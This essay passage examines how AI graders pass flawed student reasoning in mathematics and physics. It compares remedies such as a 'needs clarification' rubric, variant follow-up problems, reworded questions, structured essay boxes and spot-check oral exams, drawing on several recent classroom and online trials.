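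## Follow-up questions and feedback that do not depend on the verdict

A question such as (−5) − (−8) can help a teacher estimate how many false passes a grader makes, and it can also help the student if the system asks it right after they answer (−8) − (−5). The student's response provides new evidence, whereas a second label or a confidence threshold relies only on the explanation the student has already given.

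### A rubric with room for doubt

Mathematics examiners often give one mark for the answer and another for the method, so a student can earn the answer mark without the method mark. Imran and Bulathwela built a grading rubric on this distinction in *The Correct Answer Trap*. It has four categories:

- **Clear reasoning:** the answer is right and the method is valid.
- **Needs clarification:** the answer is right, but the explanation is too brief to judge.
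- **Misconception detected:** the answer is right, but the explanation shows flawed reasoning.
- **Wrong answer.**

An answer key can identify wrong answers, so the model is mainly needed to sort the right ones. Without the "needs clarification" category, it would have to classify every brief explanation as either sound or flawed.

Imran and Bulathwela tried the rubric on 3,702 Eedi responses, including 2,221 sound explanations and 61 hidden misconceptions. They used Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model that can run on consumer hardware.

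| Model's label | Gemma, hidden misconceptions | Gemma, sound explanations | Gemini, hidden misconceptions | Gemini, sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception detected | 83.6% | 18.0% | 70.5% | 8.9% |
| Needs clarification | 11.5% | about 20% | 18.0% | about 17% |
| Clear reasoning | about 5% | 62.4% | about 11% | 74.1% |

(The approximate figures are what is left over, assuming that the models never labelled a right answer as wrong.)

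Gemma would give plain confirmation to only about 3 of the 61 students with a hidden misconception, and Gemini to about 7, compared with 26 for the BERT classifier described earlier. But Gemma and Gemini also did not accept many sound explanations. In the companion study, which had no "needs clarification" category, Gemini accepted 94% of sound explanations.

Hidden misconceptions are so rare that most of the flags are wrong. Out of 1,000 responses like those on Eedi, about 600 have sound reasoning and 16 hide a misconception. Gemma detects 0.836 × 16, or about 13.4, of the hidden misconceptions and wrongly flags 0.18 × 600, or 108, of the sound explanations. The share of its flags that are right is therefore:

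13.4 / (13.4 + 108) ≈ 11%

That is about eight false alarms for every real detection. Gemini would raise just under five.

Imran and Bulathwela's own BERT results suggest that they go too far in concluding that a classifier can't do this job alone "at any foreseeable accuracy". BERT wrongly flagged only 0.7% of sound explanations, so by the same arithmetic about two-thirds of its flags would be right. It misses 43% of the hidden misconceptions, but a teacher with little time might still prefer its short, fairly reliable list.

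Giving Gemma a mark scheme, which describes the expected reasoning, reduced the share of sound explanations it wrongly flagged from 25.4% to 18.0% without changing its detection rate. In the example above, about 44 fewer students would get a false alarm. The mark scheme probably helps the model recognize a valid method that a student has described very briefly.

The choice of categories affected the model's accuracy much more than the wording of the prompt did. Small changes in wording changed its balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the types of response) by one percentage point, while a more holistic rubric lowered it by 27 points.

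### Detect, verify, escalate

The rubric is the first step in Imran and Bulathwela's system, described at the start. The system asks a follow-up question when an explanation is unclear and checks suspected misconceptions before passing them to a teacher.

They describe two kinds of follow-up. A variant problem is a similar question that a student with the suspected misconception would get wrong. A probe asks about the step the student left out.

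Integer subtraction shows what a variant can add. A student who answers (−8) − (−5) by working out 8 − 5 and adding a minus sign may be following the faulty rule described earlier. But a student with a valid method could write almost the same thing, because taking the minus sign outside the brackets gives −(8 − 5) = −3. The two methods give different answers to (−5) − (−8):

- Valid method: −(5 − 8) = −(−3) = 3
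- Faulty rule: 8 − 5 = 3, then a minus sign, giving −3

A student who answers −3 very probably follows the faulty rule. Checking this takes only an answer key, so the result doesn't depend on the AI grader that was initially unsure.

A probe suits cases where the explanation is too vague to suggest a particular mistake. For the Purdue essay that never mentions direction, the probe could be "Which way does the force on the bottom block point, and why?" Because the student replies in words, a grader has to interpret the reply and could make another false pass. A variant is safer when the system has a specific misconception to test.

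Verification could also make the teacher's workload manageable. Suppose that 90% of students with a real misconception get the variant wrong, along with 10% of students with sound reasoning. The teacher would then see about 23 of the 121 students whom Gemma flags, about 12 with a misconception and 11 without one.

Those percentages are invented, because nobody has collected the data. Imran and Bulathwela had a model write follow-up questions for seven of the hidden misconceptions, but no student had answered them when the paper came out.

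### What an unnecessary question costs

Imran and Bulathwela consider false alarms harmless in an automated tutor because explaining your reasoning is good practice anyway. When a student's reasoning is sound, an unnecessary question such as "How did you decide on the sign?" is better than saying the reasoning contains a misconception. The student can just answer the question, but might abandon the sound reasoning if told it is wrong.

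Still, the tutor ends up asking many questions, especially because it also has to follow up every explanation that needs clarification. The table compares three policies for the same 1,000 responses.

| Who gets a follow-up question | Hidden misconceptions reached (of 16) | Students with sound reasoning questioned (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone Gemini doesn't label "clear" | 14 | 155 |
| Anyone Gemma doesn't label "clear" | 15 | 226 |
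| Everyone with a right answer | 16 | 600 |

Even with Gemini, 11 students with sound reasoning would answer an extra question for every hidden misconception it reached.

Some students will resent follow-up questions once they have found the answer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI tutor with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. Human tutors approved or changed every message before a pupil saw it. Their most common reason for changing one (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't get exasperated. One tutor said that when the AI asked a pupil who had found the answer to "dig a little deeper", the pupil would reply, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

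Students can also ignore a question. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) found that students in one course ignored about a quarter of the questions and suggestions from an AI assistant used as a discussion partner. Students use optional help even less. In a two-year school trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) found that the typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A bare answer is enough for a variant problem but nearly useless for a probe, which is another reason to prefer variants with reluctant students.

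Follow-up questions can also damage students' trust. If the system questions only doubtful answers, students will soon learn that a question means "you are probably wrong", and they will take it as the accusation it was supposed to replace. The system could avoid this by also questioning a random sample of students whose explanations looked clear. Their replies would also help the teacher find false passes.

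### Trials of AI tutors that ask questions

The best recent evidence for follow-up questions comes from students who already knew they were wrong. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults online who couldn't yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each participant practised on three problems. After an attempt, some saw only the correct equation, some also read a standard explanation, and some read an additional AI-written explanation of their own mistake. A fourth group talked to an AI tutor that asked guiding questions without giving away the answer.

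One participant's equation for the perimeter of a yard left out the side with a 10-foot gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter with no gate, then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only part of it. The participant then corrected the equation. In total, participants fixed 131 of their 206 errors (64%) this way.

On later test questions similar to the practice questions, this group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that had read explanations. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the group did no better on the other questions. Its sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, but participants found them less frustrating and less effortful, the opposite of what Asher and colleagues had predicted.

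That can be reconciled with the British pupils' impatience, because the situations differ. Someone who has just made a mistake has a reason to welcome questions. A student who has the right answer, or thinks they have, sees questions only as a delay, and this includes students whose wrong work was marked correct. When an equation was correct, the fencing tutor just confirmed it and explained why it was right, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to questions after a "correct" verdict.

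The British trial has the same limitation, because the tutoring started only after a wrong answer. Still, pupils who had worked with the supervised AI tutor answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for pupils who had received prewritten hints. Human supervision may have contributed to that gain.

A much larger trial included many tools that had students explain their reasoning whether or not they had made a mistake. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build AI tools for a total of 7,200 students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly in proctored exams on paper. Most instructors made students attempt problems and explain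 their reasoning before seeing answers. But their tools also included practice questions, simulations and course guides, and the trial was too small to separate the effects.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who put their reasoning into words while working with an AI tended to do better afterwards without it (a correlation of 0.36). They may have explained more because they already understood more.

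None of these studies tested follow-up questions on students whose flawed work a grader had passed, which is the case that matters most here.

### Questions that don't reward a known error

One remedy that can be applied before grading begins, recommended by Imran and Bulathwela, is to change a question's numbers if a common error would give the right answer. This exposes misconceptions that a correct answer would have hidden, and it takes none of the students' time.

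Integer subtraction shows that it can be harder than it sounds.

| Method | (−8) − (−5) | (−5) − (−8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −3 | 3 |
| Subtract the smaller number from the larger, then add a minus sign | −3 | −3 |
| Ignore the signs and subtract the smaller number from the larger | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 5 or 8 instead of −5 or −8 | −13 | −13 |

Swapping the numbers exposes the rule that caused so many hidden misconceptions on Eedi, but it lets students who ignore the signs altogether get the right answer. With any two different negative numbers, adding a minus sign at the end gives the right answer if the number with the larger absolute value comes first, and ignoring the signs does if it comes second.

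A writer who can ask only one question should therefore choose the order in which the rarer error leads to the right answer. Asking both questions is better, because each faulty method in the table gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. A pair like this is a variant problem that every student gets, whether or not an AI model has flagged a possible mistake.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because Imran and Bulathwela haven't rewritten the two risky Eedi questions and tried them on new students.

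### Essay formats that leave less unsaid

Lee and colleagues suggest a fixed essay structure to deal with omissions, which changing the numbers does not address. For the two-block question, the page could have separate boxes for the object the force acts on, the cause of the force, its direction and the reason for that direction.

In the earlier example, 100 identical essays leave out direction. Adding a separate answer box for direction would make the 40 students who have it wrong write down their mistake, and even a simple program could then find most of these mistakes.

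The boxes would also remind every student to think about direction, including those whose work the grader later wrongly passed. General reminders may have produced much of the improvement at Purdue. If they did, a structured form might achieve a similar result without an AI grader.

The drawback is that the form's box for direction shows students that direction matters, and recognizing this on their own is part of the skill in a strategy essay. Students can also guess the direction, since only two are plausible, so the box for the reason is important. Assessing what they write there still requires a grader that can tell good reasoning from bad.

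Lee and colleagues propose the format as future work and haven't tested it. A fair test would compare it with free essays and then give both groups a new problem without the boxes.

### Praise that can be checked

A "correct" verdict usually gives students nothing to disagree with. Li and colleagues suggest that the grader instead state how it interpreted the student's answer and why the answer meets the standard. In their example, the grader writes that the answer "unambiguously specifies the inputs when it says 'list x.'"

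A sentence about the student's own words is meant to reach students who skim the feedback after a pass or compare their work only loosely with the model answers, because it is short and harder to skim past. On the roller-coaster chart, each green check mark could come with the student's sentence that PyrEval matched to the idea. The student might then notice that the sentence was about something else.

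Specific praise should work best when the grader has misread the answer, and is less likely to help a student who really holds the mistaken idea. If a message repeats with approval that friction drags the bottom block in the direction of the push, a student who believes this will agree. A fluent language model could make the mistake sound even more convincing.

Li and colleagues haven't tested variant problems as a follow-up, but their interviews suggest that reflection alone has limits, since most false passes went unnoticed even when the interviewer asked about them directly. A wrong answer on a variant problem is much harder to explain away.

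They also worry about wasting the time of students who already understand, so they suggest encouraging only some students to study positive feedback. They would start with stronger students, who noticed fewer false passes in the surveys. They also mention offering extra credit for reporting a false pass, which would give students a reason to look for one.

### A check after every "correct"

The most thorough approach is to check every right answer, regardless of how the grader rates the explanation. In principle, this can catch any false pass, whether it came from an omission, a misreading or a lucky method. The main objection is the time it takes.

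*Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured that drawback in a randomized experiment with 92 adults who practised calculus online for an hour. One group only solved problems. Another also had to explain each solution after getting it right, and a language model commented on the explanation. If two attempts failed, the model supplied a good explanation. A third group picked an explanation from a list of three.

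| Group | Problems completed in an hour | Average gain on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 58.9 | 9.4 points |
| Choosing an explanation | 43.8 | 5.9 points |
| Writing an explanation | 16.9 | 9.3 points |

Writing explanations raised the time per problem from about one minute to three and a half, yet the group that wrote them improved as much as the group that solved more than three times as many problems. The differences in test results between the three groups could easily be due to chance, and a study this small could miss a moderate effect in either direction.

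The writing group did better in one respect, explaining why some test questions didn't contain enough information to answer. Its explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than those of the problems-only group, but it wasn't significantly better at choosing "not enough information" as the answer. A language model also scored the explanations, so part of the gain may come from practice at writing explanations that such a model scores highly.

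Spending an hour on far fewer problems and more explanation didn't noticeably reduce learning, which is encouraging for a revision loop. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many explanations revealed a misconception behind a right answer, or how often the model passed a flawed explanation. A written check relies on the same kind of grader that wrongly passed the work, so it may miss some of the same errors.

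A variant problem avoids that weakness and is quicker. If it took as long as an ordinary problem, a check after every "correct" would roughly double the time spent on each question a student passed. The variant has to differ in a way that exposes the faulty rule, because a student could use the same faulty rule to answer three questions of the form (−8) − (−5) correctly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a requirement that students get three answers in a row right. More students reached three in a row, but the requirement alone didn't improve their results on a later test. The study wasn't about hidden misconceptions, so this result may have other causes.

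Essay assignments rarely have a simple variant to use as a follow-up question, but a short conversation about the essay could serve the same purpose. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe a New York University course in which students handed in good project reports but often couldn't explain a single decision when questioned in class. They built a voice system that gave 73 students an oral exam about their own projects, lasting 22 to 30 minutes on average. A two-minute conversation with each of 1,000 students would cost roughly $220 at their estimate of about 11 cents a minute. AI models also grade these conversations, so a teacher would still need to listen to a sample of those that pass.
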